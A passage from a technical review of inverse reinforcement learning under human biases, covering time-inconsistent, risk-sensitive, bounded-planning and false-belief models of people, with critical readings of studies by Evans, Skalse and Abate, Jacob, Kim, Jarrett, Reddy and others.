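In the most striking case, one person has three lunches, two at the donut chain and one at the café, which they reach by Beth's long route. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and has to treat the café visit as noise, which also makes its predictions of later choices vague. Evans and colleagues' model assigns a probability of 0.59 (with a 95 per cent interval of 0.05 either way) to the person preferring the café. The long walk to the café is hard to explain if the person prefers donuts, but temptation can explain the donut visits if they prefer the café.

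A probability of 0.59 is odds of only about 1.4 to 1, so the model's inference about what this person wants is still far from certain. The probability is higher if the observer initially considers high noise less likely. The change of direction still matters in practice, because a recommender that counts visits would send this person to the donut shop.

### What the human judges thought

Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same paths, since the study had no real diners whose preferences could be checked. They reasoned that people are experts at understanding each other in simple, familiar situations.

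In the first experiment, 120 people judged either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew that the diner had accurate information, and they had seen two earlier trips that suggested the diner preferred the café. They rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3. Evans and colleagues had picked these from the most common free-form answers in a pilot. Giving in to temptation got the highest rating for Alice, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth. The alternatives were that the diner wanted variety, or simply liked donuts or a long walk.

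The second experiment removed the earlier trips and the guarantee of accurate information. It also allowed the two donut branches to differ in quality, and closed the noodle shop on Beth's route. This time 31 people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's, in their own words, and Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into four categories that the model could also score:

- The diner did not know that the nearer donut branch was open.
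- The diner wrongly thought that the noodle shop was open.
- The diner preferred the farther branch to the nearer one.
- The diner was naive (for Alice's path) or sophisticated (for Beth's).

Few answers fell outside these categories. For both paths, people and the model agreed on the three highest-scoring explanations. This is a lenient test, since a random choice of three out of four would match one time in four. Both also ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above time inconsistency, which is more interesting. The model does so because temptation explains these paths only within a narrow range of rewards, as the bounds on Beth's café show, and Bayesian inference penalises explanations that depend on such a coincidence. People may have ranked the explanations this way for other reasons.

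In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and were asked which restaurant the diner preferred. Of these, 54 per cent chose the café, and the model gave it a probability of 59 per cent. This is weak evidence for the model, although Evans and colleagues describe it as a majority agreeing with it. Their reported margin of 7 points either way already includes an even split, and the usual formula for 50 independent answers gives a margin of about 14 points. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because 54 per cent is the share of people who chose the café and 59 per cent is the model's confidence in it. If all 50 people had been 59 per cent confident in the café and had named their best guess, all 50 would have chosen it.

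The experiments make a decent case that people interpret behaviour in terms of temptation and ignorance rather than simply counting choices. They can't show that these interpretations are correct, because Alice and Beth are fictional and have no true preferences to compare them with. The judges may also have relied on ordinary ideas about donuts and vegetarian cafés as much as on the paths. Repeating the task with two unfamiliar restaurant names would have helped to separate these two influences. Evans and colleagues list alternatives to human judges as a priority for further work.

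### People who dislike risk

People's attitudes to risk are also known to differ from those of the standard planner, which maximizes only average reward. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, by Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, starts from a puzzle due to Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People prefer to bet on the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black, although no single estimate of the second urn's contents justifies both choices.

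Their model replaces the single estimate with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions. The person judges an uncertain cost $Z$ by the worst average in the set:

$$\rho(Z)=\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_p[Z].$$

If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the true distribution, the person is risk-neutral, and if it contains every distribution, they plan for the worst case. Suppose following a car closely gives a loss of 10 if it brakes and 0 otherwise, while hanging back gives a loss of 4. If the chance of braking is 0.3, following closely is better, with an expected loss of 3. A driver whose set includes probabilities up to 0.85 treats the expected loss as 8.5 and hangs back. An observer who assumes the driver is risk-neutral would have to conclude that they mind distance less, or collisions more, than they do.

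In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) extended the model to longer plans and tested it on ten people in a driving simulator. Each person followed a car that made a random manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds. The researchers fitted the model to one minute of driving and tested it on another. For all ten drivers, the risk-sensitive model predicted following distance with less error than a risk-neutral version, by 2.6 to 22 per cent. The gains were largest for the cautious drivers, as expected if the model captures sensitivity to risk.

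For the driver with the largest gain, the two versions inferred very similar cost weights, so nearly all of the improvement came from the set $\mathcal{P}$. In that driver's set, the chance of braking ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85, but the true chance was 0.3. This may not reflect a dislike of risk. The drivers weren't told the probabilities, so this one may have come to believe from a minute or two of practice that the car braked often. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their set mixes risk aversion with uncertainty about the probabilities.

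*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) points out that attitudes to risk can also depend on past winnings. For example, a person who already has 1,000 euros may gamble on winning 150, while a person with nothing takes a safe 50. The paper represents this with a curve that converts total reward into satisfaction. Even when the observer already knows the reward function, many such curves fit the choices made in one environment, and some of them predict the wrong behaviour elsewhere. Demonstrations in several environments narrow down the possible curves.

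### Knowing the bias is not enough

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how much of the reward unlimited data would reveal to an observer who knows the agent's bias and its exact strength. In its running example, joining a gym gives a reward of $-1$, exercising at the next step gives $-16$, and the benefits one step later give $30$. The person can go home at any point before exercising, for a reward of $0$. With $k=1$, the whole plan is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$ at the outset, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so going home looks better.

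A naive planner joins and then goes home. A sophisticated planner foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate add a resolute planner, who sticks to their initial preferences and so joins and exercises. With exponential discounting, all three would behave the same way.

Carl and Dana are both sophisticated, but their rewards differ. Carl has the rewards above. Dana finds exercise only mildly unpleasant (a reward of −2), but gets only 2 from it afterwards.

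| | Cost of exercise | Benefit | Value of exercising once a member | Undiscounted total of joining and exercising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 16 | 30 | −1 | 13 |
| Dana | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Carl and Dana both stay at home, and each option they face has the same value to Carl as it does to Dana. Their behaviour is therefore identical at any level of noise, and more observations of the same kind would not help tell them apart. Yet Carl would be much better off with a push towards the gym, while Dana is right to stay at home.

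Skalse and Abate prove that this is normal. For naive and sophisticated planners, behaviour determines the reward only up to a version of potential shaping adapted to their discounting. In nearly every environment, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in the inconsistent person but a different best policy for an exponential discounter. The exception is a discounter whose $\gamma$ equals the weight the observed person gives to the next step relative to the present. In the gym example that weight is ½, and with $\gamma=½$ joining and exercising is worth −1.5 to both Carl and Dana.

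This weakens the case for modelling biases, because a helpful observer hopes to learn what Alice would choose if she were consistent. (Treating the undiscounted total as her real preference is an assumption that her behaviour doesn't support over the alternatives.) But the theorems are less damaging than they may sound, because they assume a single environment and tasks of bounded length. They also show that a misleading twin exists without showing that it is plausible. An observer with good prior knowledge of how unpleasant exercise is could rule out that Carl has Dana's rewards.

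A new kind of choice would also distinguish Carl from Dana. If each were offered a membership that they sign today and that forces them to exercise, Carl would value it at 1 and sign, while Dana would value it at $-1-2/2+2/3\approx-1.3$ and refuse.

Economists make a similar recommendation. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study sophisticated people who discount exponentially but also multiply all future rewards by a present-bias factor, where 1 means no bias. They prove that for any values of the two discount parameters, some reward function fits the observed choices perfectly, so one cannot tell from the choices alone whether the person is biased. If some circumstances change a person's future rewards without changing today's, this variation usually identifies both parameters in principle, but in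 practice it gives a precise estimate of their product and poor estimates of each. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for people who pay to restrict their own future options, as Carl does.

Evans and colleagues could infer Alice's discounting from one walk because they restricted the possible rewards. Their basic example assumes that both donut branches are equally good and that nobody enjoys a detour for its own sake. Without the second assumption, a liking for long walks would also explain Beth's path. The evidence for temptation therefore depends on these assumptions, which are reasonable for choosing lunch but much harder to defend for decisions about a career or marriage.

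### The price of an explicit model

Evans and colleagues write each planner as a short program in WebPPL, a language that automates Bayesian inference, so adding a bias takes only a few lines. Running the inference is harder because they divide each continuous unknown into a grid and enumerate every combination. Ten grid values for each of ten unknowns would give ten billion combinations for each type of discounter, and each combination requires solving the planning problem again. The inference also requires separate values for every imagined delay if the planner is naive, and for every belief the planner might come to hold if it is uncertain. This works for a few restaurants on a grid, but that is far smaller than the 200 million road segments that noisy models handle in Google Maps. Methods have so far scaled up partly by modelling simpler biases. For example, one method reviewed by Kim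 and colleagues infers a separate discount rate for each person, but it assumes exponential discounting, and its environments are still small enough to list every state.

The observer must also specify each bias in advance. Some of the human judges thought that a diner who had been to the café twice might just want a change, but Evans and colleagues' planner cannot represent that motive. An observer using the planner would have to attribute the diner's choice to noise, temptation or a false belief, and could become confident in the wrong explanation. Skalse and Abate, in their longer study of misspecification, accept that findings from psychology can make human models more accurate but think it unrealistic to expect any model to be free of error. Limited planning is a likely source of error here. As in the snack example, a short planning horizon can look like steep discounting, which an observer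 using this model would interpret as a weakness for temptation.

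## Modelling limits on planning

A person can discount the future steeply or hold false beliefs and still plan perfectly given that discounting and those beliefs. Real people also plan imperfectly, because tracing the consequences of every option takes more time and memory than they have. A model of a person can represent this by limiting the planner's computation instead of adding errors to its plan. The observer can then try to infer the limit along with the reward.

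### Two mazes with the same best route

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, illustrate the difference with a person walking through mazes that contain an orange star and a blue one. When both stars are easy to reach, the person heads for the orange star. When the route to the orange star is harder to find, but not longer, the person goes to the blue star.

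Noisy rationality cannot produce this switch. Its predictions depend only on $Q^*$, which reflects what each star is worth and the length of the best route to it. The number of dead ends a person must rule out to find that route makes no difference. If the orange star is worth 3, the blue star is worth 1 and both are ten steps away, the model with $\beta=1$ gives the orange star a probability of 0.88 in both the easy maze and the hard one.

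Suppose the person chooses the orange star 90 per cent of the time in easy mazes and 20 per cent of the time in hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the noisily rational observer can do no better than predict 55 per cent for every maze. At $\beta=1$ this implies that the orange star is worth only $\ln(0.55/0.45)\approx0.2$ more than the blue one, whereas the easy mazes alone would imply a difference of 2.2.

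Letting $\beta$ vary with the state, as some models of uneven skill do, only partly solves the problem. A lower $\beta$ in hard mazes can bring the orange star's share down towards 50 per cent but never below it, because the better of two options is always at least as likely to be chosen as the worse one. An observer who sees the person reliably take the blue star in hard mazes still has to conclude that the person prefers it.

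### Inferring a budget

Jacob and colleagues replace the noise with a budget $b$, the amount of computation a person does before acting. In their latent inference budget model, person $i$ draws a budget at each step from a personal distribution $p(b\mid\eta_i)$, runs a planning procedure for that long and acts on the result. The observer sees only the action, and so adds up the possibilities:

$$P(a\mid s,R,\eta_i)=\sum_b p(b\mid\eta_i)\,\pi(a\mid s,R,b).$$

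The observer then looks for the reward function $R$ and the personal parameters $\eta_i$ that make all the observed actions most likely. Usually everyone shares one reward function, such as winning at chess, and only the budgets differ. The undecided observer in the snack example made a similar calculation with two budgets, only one of which reached the meal, but assumed that the person's budget stayed the same.

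Jacob and colleagues get the predictions for every budget in the sum from a single run of the planner. They use anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and still give an answer, and which compute each new answer by doing a small, fixed amount of work on the previous one. To search a maze one step deeper, for example, the algorithm only has to add the neighbours of the squares it has just reached. A search to depth 20 passes through all the shallower depths, so it gives all twenty predictions in 20 units of work, compared with $1+2+\dots+20=210$ for twenty separate searches.

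Jacob and colleagues tested the model on mazes, chess and a colour game. In the mazes and chess, it predicted the next move, and in the colour game, it predicted which colour a speaker meant. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Task | Whose behaviour | Budget model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Simulated agents | 44% | 20% (noise) |
| Colour game, players grouped by skill | People | 84.0% | 83.9% (noise) |
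| Colour game, rounds grouped by difficulty | People | 82.7% | 83.5% (noise) |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | People | 44.17% | 43.77% (adjustable exploration) |

In the mazes, five agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps looked for the best of five exits. Each agent searched as far as its budget allowed and judged the squares it reached by a rule of thumb that favoured squares close to valuable exits and ignored the walls. The observer was given this rule and had to infer the exit values and the budgets. The budget model recovered the budgets almost perfectly, while the noise model assigned similar values of $\beta$ to all five agents.

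The margin of 44 to 20 is less impressive than it looks, partly because Jacob and colleagues generated the behaviour with the same planner that the budget model assumes, as a check under ideal conditions. The noise model also did worse than a random guess among the four directions, which would be right 25 per cent of the time. Its score shows how badly noise can misdescribe a limited search, but it is also easy to beat. For anyone interested in preferences, the source of the budget model's errors matters most. Jacob and colleagues suggest that they came entirely from the exit values it had inferred, which would mean that the model was right about the agents' limits and partly wrong about their preferences. Some errors were probably unavoidable, since the agents chose with some randomness.

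The colour game data come from 948 recorded games between pairs of people. The speaker sees three colours and describes one so that the listener can pick it out. The budget counts rounds of reasoning about the other player. A speaker with no budget names the colour as they would in any context, while one who thinks about the listener may call a purple patch "blue" because another patch is also purple. Budgets hardly affected the predictions, and a model in which everyone spoke literally scored 83.3 per cent. The inferred budgets still followed a sensible pattern. Speakers reasoned about the listener only in the hardest rounds, and the weakest of six skill groups always spoke literally, while stronger groups sometimes did not. The noise parameter showed no clear pattern of this kind.

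In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines. The alternative model, instead of adding noise, fixes the size of the search and adjusts how far it relies on the player's habitual moves. The budget model's lead of 0.4 percentage points stayed about as small when Jacob and colleagues grouped the moves by the opponent's rating or by the time allowed. The budgets again made sense, as they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time per move. But this test did not infer any preferences. Jacob and colleagues took it as given that players want to win, learned how good each position is from about 6 million moves, and fixed those values before fitting the budgets to another 75,000 moves. The results with real people therefore support budgets as a description of how people think, but provide little evidence on whether budgets improve the inference of what people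 want.

### One limit per person

The ten-step horizon that worked best in Google Maps was the same for every driver. A natural refinement is to give each person their own fixed planning limit.

*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) models limits on planning in drivers merging into traffic. The limit is on how deeply a driver reasons about other drivers, not how many steps ahead the driver looks. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects and maximises immediate reward. A level-1 driver expects everyone else to be at level 0, a level-2 driver expects everyone else at level 1, and so on.

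Suppose two drivers with the same preferences want to merge. The first reasons at level 1, expects the driver alongside to ignore them, and waits. The second reasons at level 2, expects the driver alongside to make way, and pulls in. An observer who assumes that every driver reasons at level 1 will have to attribute the second driver's move to a lack of concern for safety.

Tian and colleagues avoid this by starting with all levels equally likely and updating after every action:

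$$P(k\mid a_1,\dots,a_t)\;\propto\;\prod_{j=1}^{t}\pi^{k}(a_j\mid s_j),$$

where $\pi^k$ is the policy of a level-$k$ driver under the current estimate of the reward. They then adjust the reward, weighting each level by its probability, and repeat.

The method was trained on 30 real merges and tested on 15 others. Its accuracy in predicting whether a driver would yield was 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a model that treated every driver as level 1 and 0.60 for one that assigned the roles of leader and follower in advance. If each of the two drivers in a merge counts once, these accuracies correspond to 28, 22 and 18 correct predictions out of 30, so the method beat the level-1 model by only six predictions.

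The choice of human model also changed the inferred preferences. When Tian and colleagues inferred the drivers' levels of reasoning, merging drivers appeared to balance progress, comfort and safety, while drivers with the right of way cared mainly about progress and comfort. Under the level-1 model, both groups appeared to care mostly about safety and comfort. Tian and colleagues find the first result more intuitive because drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to others. Their reading is plausible, but these drivers' true preferences are unknown. With simulated drivers who did reason in levels, the method recovered the reward weights well.

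A fixed reasoning level may be too simple even for one merge. Tian and colleagues noticed that some drivers seemed to try to out-think each other at the start of an encounter, and suggest letting the level change over time.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, represent the limit by a discount factor. They consider people who share one reward function but look ahead to different, unknown extents, such as doctors who have the same goals for a patient but take the patient off a ventilator at different speeds. Under the soft choice rule, person $k$ satisfies

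$$\alpha\log\pi_k(a\mid s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s')+\gamma_kV_k(s')\big]-V_k(s)$$

for every state and action, where $V_k(s)$ is what state $s$ is worth to that person. Once the observer guesses the discount factors $\gamma_k$, these equations are linear in the unknown rewards and values, and the observer can check whether they have a solution.

More people make this check stricter, because each person adds one equation for every action in every state but only one new unknown per state. With too few people, a wrong guess can pass. In a small simulated environment with two people, Yao and colleagues found that every pair of discount factors they tried was compatible with exactly one reward function, apart from an added constant. An observer with the wrong discount factors would therefore have been confident in a single false answer. About 40 per cent of these reward functions did badly on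 new tasks. With three people, only the true discount factors passed, both in that environment and in two others.

This is one of the more hopeful results about inferring a limit and a reward together, but it relies on the strong assumption that people differ in their discount factors and all want exactly the same things. The observer can then attribute every difference in behaviour to the limit. The check also uses each person's exact choice probabilities, which real data only approximate, so estimates of the limits may be less precise in practice. One of the two algorithms that Yao and colleagues propose, which assumes error-free planning, correctly ranked three people by patience but did not recover the values of their discount factors.

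### Foresight that changes with the situation

People may also look further ahead in some situations than in others. In November 2026, Kim and colleagues introduced SC-AIRL (state-conditional adversarial IRL) to allow for this. It is one of the methods that train a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the model's. For each person, it learns one reward function, several policies with different planning depths, and a router that gives the probability $p(h\mid s)$ of using depth $h$ in state $s$. The predicted behaviour is the mixture

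$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=\sum_h p(h\mid s)\,\pi^h(a\mid s).$$

A policy of depth $h$ learns from the explicit sum of the rewards over the next $h$ steps and a rough learned estimate of the rewards after that. Unlike the shortsighted diner, it therefore takes some account of what lies beyond its horizon. Kim and colleagues point out that if the estimate were perfect, all depths would give an action the same credit on average, so depth matters only because the estimates are imperfect. They also prove that no exponential discount can reproduce a cutoff, because $\gamma^k$ never reaches zero, while the weight under a cutoff reaches zero at step $h$. But the proof covers only the explicitly added rewards. Since the estimate also includes later rewards, the proof does not establish that a depth limit and a discount lead to different behaviour.

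Kim and colleagues applied SC-AIRL to two computer tasks. In the first, 52 people crossed roads on foot within 30 seconds while avoiding cars, and the planning depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 actions. In the second, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway, and the planning depths ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The next table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the person's, on maps and traffic scenarios not used in training.

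| Model | Pedestrian task | Highway task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL, no depth limit | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| SC-AIRL, depth depends on the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The router, which chooses the depth by state, improves on the mixture that stays fixed within each episode by 3 to 4 percentage points. This is the fairest comparison because both use the same policies. On the pedestrian task, about two thirds of the total improvement over standard adversarial IRL comes from using a single limited depth.

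Direct imitation still predicts individual steps best. On the highway, people did nothing in 79.4 per cent of the held-out steps, so a model that always predicted "do nothing" would have matched direct imitation and beaten SC-AIRL. Kim and colleagues also let the models play the tasks themselves. On the pedestrian task, the standard method waited too little by 15.5 percentage points, and SC-AIRL by 4.9. SC-AIRL's success rate differed from each person's by 17.8 points on average, compared with 28.0 for the standard method. With only eight held-out episodes per person, even a perfect model would have shown a gap of about 12 points. On the highway, the corresponding gaps in how often the models overtook every car were almost equal, at 11.9 and 12.3 points.

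Better imitation did not change the inferred preferences much. For each person, Kim and colleagues correlated the rewards that SC-AIRL gave to actions with those from the standard method. The average correlation was about 0.75 on the pedestrian task and 0.86 on the highway task. Rewards from two SC-AIRL runs that differed only in their random elements correlated at about 0.80 and 0.87, so run-to-run variation is large enough to account for most of the disagreement between the methods.

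The design of SC-AIRL partly explains this. Kim and colleagues learn the reward while giving all depths equal weight in every state, and fit the router only afterwards, with the reward and the policies frozen, so what they learn from the router about a person's foresight can't correct the estimate of that person's preferences. They also tried training everything together, but this imitated people less well, matching about 72 per cent of actions instead of 77 on the full data. The agreement between methods could mean that the standard reward was roughly right, or that both methods share an error. Nobody can check, because the true reward is unknown, and Kim and colleagues treat the learned reward only as a description of a person within one task.

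They also asked whether inferred depth relates to personality. On the pedestrian task, people with higher anxiety scores varied their depth less ($r=-0.295$, $p=0.033$). The correlation weakened to $-0.225$ ($p=0.108$) when they controlled for task performance. Simulations showed that it could also arise if anxious people favoured certain depths overall, without adapting less to the situation.

Kim and colleagues compared how much a person's planning depth changed near a vehicle with their score for motor impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking. With task score controlled, the correlation was $-0.245$ on the pedestrian task ($p=0.080$) and $+0.423$ on the highway task ($p=0.003$). They explain the opposite signs by noting that people generally planned less deeply near cars when on foot and more deeply near cars when driving, so more impulsive people made the usual adjustment more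 strongly. This may be right, but the hypothesis is easy to satisfy because it can fit a correlation of either sign. The stronger result, from the highway task, also uses the less reliable measure. Estimates of the highway adjustment agreed only weakly between training runs (0.17 to 0.28), although averaging three runs will have helped somewhat.

### Charging for departures from a default

Budgets and depths require the observer to specify a planning procedure that the person cuts short. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, take another route, which they call inverse bounded rational control. The person has a default, a set of probabilities $\pi_0(a)$ for what they would do without much thought, and pays a price for departing from it. The size of the departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the information needed to turn one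 distribution into another:

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

If each unit of information costs $\alpha$, the best policy for such a person is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'}\pi_0(a')\,e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}}.$$

When the default $\pi_0$ gives every action the same probability, it cancels, leaving the exponential rule with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. Noisy rationality is therefore the special case in which a person who did not think at all would choose uniformly at random.

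People's defaults are rarely uniform. Suppose a commuter's default is to take the usual road 90 per cent of the time, another road is better by 2 points, and $\alpha=1$. The odds of taking the better road are $0.1e^2/0.9\approx0.82$, a probability of 45 per cent. An observer who assumes a uniform default would infer that the better road is worse by about 0.2 points. The observer would get the direction of the preference wrong as well as its size, and no change to $\beta$ would correct this.

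Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, describe a ship's captain with the same kind of limit. Port A is worth 10, port B 5 and port C 1, and entering dangerous waters carries a penalty of 100. Steering always works as intended, so a perfect planner would take the narrow direct route to port A. The captain is under a heavy mental load and expects to make mistakes on that route, so he or she takes a route to port B that leaves more room for error. Even with unlimited data, an observer who assumes optimal behaviour must reject the captain's true rewards, because going to B is a mistake under those rewards.

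Çelikok and colleagues use this example to prove that standard IRL can rule out the true reward function if the observer assumes that behaviour is strictly optimal. An observer who assumes noisy rationality would not rule out any reward function completely, but could still get the order of the ports wrong, as with the commuter's roads. Çelikok and colleagues also characterise the rewards that fit such a captain by treating the problem as a game in which the captain has no better reply to their own pattern of behaviour. To use this characterisation, the observer must still choose in advance what form the rewards can take.

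Jarrett and colleagues add two more penalties, both on beliefs. The first is for departing from a neutral view of how the environment works. When this penalty is small, a person drifts towards views on which their plans turn out well, which Jarrett and colleagues call optimism. The second is for surprise, so a person may resist changing their mind or, if the sign is reversed, change it too readily.

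They use a simulated clinic to show what these biases do to ordinary IRL. Half the patients are ill, and each test is right 70 per cent of the time. The doctor loses 1 for each test, earns 10 for a correct diagnosis and loses 36 for a wrong one. Two positive tests raise the probability of illness to 84 per cent, and three raise it to 93 per cent. An unbiased doctor waits for the third, but two biased doctors stop after the second. One is optimistic and overreacts to each result, while the other interprets the results correctly but requires less evidence before deciding.

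Standard Bayesian IRL inferred that the first doctor weighted the harm of a wrong diagnosis 2.7 times as heavily as the benefit of a correct one, and the second doctor 2.6 times. The true ratio for both was 3.6. The method therefore made two different biases look like the same relaxed attitude to errors. Inverse bounded rational control did tell the doctors apart, but Jarrett and colleagues had given it the true rewards and left only the parameters describing their biases to infer. They consider this a strength because an investigator often knows what a doctor ought to value and wants to know how the doctor falls short. The experiment therefore shows the harm of ignoring biases, but not how to infer biases and preferences together.

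Jarrett and colleagues also analysed real decisions about whether to order brain scans, using records of 1,737 people from a study of Alzheimer's disease. They assumed that a scan costs 1 and that near-certainty about the patient's condition is worth 2.5. The inferred price of optimism, which is higher when decisions are less optimistic, was 3.86 for all patients together, about 600 for those with a genetic risk factor, about 920 for women and about 2,270 for patients over 75. Jarrett and colleagues note that this caution matches medical knowledge about who is at risk. However, they assumed the same rewards for every group. If clinicians valued certainty more for older patients, this would have appeared in the results as a difference in beliefs. Fixing the reward in advance therefore makes real differences in preferences look like biases, which is the reverse of the usual error in IRL.

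## Modelling attention and beliefs about how the environment works

A person who plans perfectly will still make mistakes if they have false beliefs about how their environment works. For example, pushing a boat's tiller, the lever attached to the rudder, to the left turns the boat to the right. A beginner who expects the opposite will push left to reach the left bank, and the boat will head for the right bank. An observer who assumes that the beginner understands the tiller will conclude that they wanted to go right.

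Beth may have been unsure about the state of the world, in her case whether the noodle shop was open. The beginner knows where the boat is, but their internal dynamics model is wrong about what a push does. Someone who knows the real rules can make similar mistakes, so a limit on planning can look like a false belief. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, point out that people may plan with simplified rules because the real ones demand too much computation.

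### Learning what people think the controls do

Suppose the beginner values one bank 2 points more than the other, and $\beta=1$, so they make the push they think will take them to the bank they prefer with probability 0.881. The observer thinks it equally likely that the beginner understands the tiller or has it backwards. The observer then learns nothing about the destination from a push to the left, or even from a hundred pushes, because a beginner who wants the left bank and has the tiller backwards is as likely to push left as one who wants the right bank and understands the tiller.

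The observer can resolve this ambiguity by asking the beginner to steer to the left bank. If the beginner then pushes the tiller left twice, the probability that they think this turns the boat left rises to 98 per cent. When the beginner next pushes left on a trip of their own choosing, the observer can be 87 per cent sure that they want the left bank.

Reddy and colleagues turn this procedure into an algorithm called inverse soft Q-learning. The observer watches a person do several training tasks with known reward functions $R_i$ and looks for the internal dynamics $T$ that best explain the person's actions. The person's soft Q-function for each task has to satisfy

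$$Q_i(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q_i(s',a')}\Big].$$

The algorithm adjusts $T$ and all the $Q_i$ together to make the observed actions as likely as possible under the exponential choice rule, with a penalty for violating this equation. It cannot learn $T$ from recorded outcomes instead, because the person expected different outcomes from those that happened.

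A single training task is not enough to identify $T$, because the observer could explain any action by supposing that the person thought it led straight to the goal. Tasks with different goals make such explanations harder, because the same $T$ has to fit the person's behaviour in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also try restricting $T$ so that the person expects each action to do what some available action really does, like someone who has mixed up two buttons.

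In a simulated grid with 49 possible targets, the algorithm learned the beliefs of users whose arrow keys were scrambled. It was more accurate with more training tasks and when the keys were scrambled in the same way everywhere. Reddy and colleagues then used the learned beliefs to infer unknown rewards. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed when it assumed that the user understood the keys, but succeeded when it used the learned beliefs. Inferring beliefs and rewards at the same time beat random guessing but did much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but that the correct beliefs are then usually too hard to learn in practice.

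Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 games without help. The algorithm was given the landing site and fitted the players' beliefs about the game's physics to how they played. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Reddy and colleagues used this result to build a helper. When a player pressed a key, the helper computed where the player expected the craft to go and fired the thruster that would bring it closest to that point.

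| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| "My intended actions were carried out" (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" (1 to 7) | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |

Players also landed successfully more often and crashed less often with help ($p<0.0001$ for both). This is good evidence that the helper was useful, but weaker evidence that it inferred the players' beliefs correctly. The craft flew 30 per cent more slowly with help, which would make landing easier whatever the player believed. Slow reactions could also make a player seem to believe the game was slower than it was. A second helper that only slowed the craft would have tested these explanations.

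Reddy and colleagues also found no individual differences. They fitted the helper's model to earlier players' games and confirmed that fitting it to each player's own games gave the same model. They did not infer unknown rewards from these players, so the evidence that learned beliefs improve reward inference comes only from simulation.

The method requires an observer to know the real dynamics and the rewards in the training tasks. The person's beliefs must also stay fixed, which excludes someone who is still learning the controls. In the continuous tasks, the models of these beliefs had at most seven unknown parameters.

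### Inferring beliefs from a person who sees only part of the world

The lander's player could see the whole screen, but people often have to act on partial and noisy information. The observer also cannot see what they perceive. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues, 2020 version) presents a method for inferring a person's rewards and beliefs in this situation.

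Its test case is a task from neuroscience. A firefly blinks briefly on a virtual plain, and the player steers to where it was, earning a reward for stopping close enough. The moving texture of the ground gives the player a noisy sense of speed, but there are no landmarks, so the player has to keep track of their position. The observer sees the player's movements and joystick inputs, but not what the player perceives or believes.

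Kwon and colleagues first describe the player with a list of numbers, $\theta$, which includes how far the player thinks the joystick moves them, how noisy they think their movements and vision are, and what they value. A second list, $\phi$, describes the real world, and the observer knows it. The player does whatever is best according to $\theta$, even where $\theta$ differs from $\phi$.

In the model, the player tracks their position with a belief $b_t$, which consists of an estimate of the current state and its uncertainty. After each movement, the player predicts the new state from $\theta$ and corrects the prediction with what they see, using a standard formula, the extended Kalman filter. For example, a player may think each push of the joystick moves them 1 metre when it really moves them 0.8. If they give their prediction and their vision equal weight, they will on average believe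 that a push moves them 0.9 metres. If a firefly is 8 metres away, they will stop after about 8.9 pushes, having travelled only 7.1 metres. An observer who assumes the player's beliefs are accurate might conclude that the player didn't think the last metre was worth the effort.

Several combinations of beliefs can produce the same average error. A player who expects a push to move them 0.93 metres, and gives vision only a quarter of the weight, also ends up estimating that they move 0.9 metres per push. To tell these players apart, the observer needs other evidence, such as how much their stopping points vary, because noise in vision has a larger effect on the player who relies more on vision.

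The observer also needs to know what a person with a given $\theta$ would do. Solving the planning problem separately for every candidate $\theta$ would take too long, so Kwon and colleagues train one neural network on the whole range. The network takes both the belief and $\theta$ as inputs, and each training episode uses a new randomly chosen $\theta$. The trained network is a policy $\pi(a\mid b;\theta)$ that gives the best action for any belief and any $\theta$ in the range.

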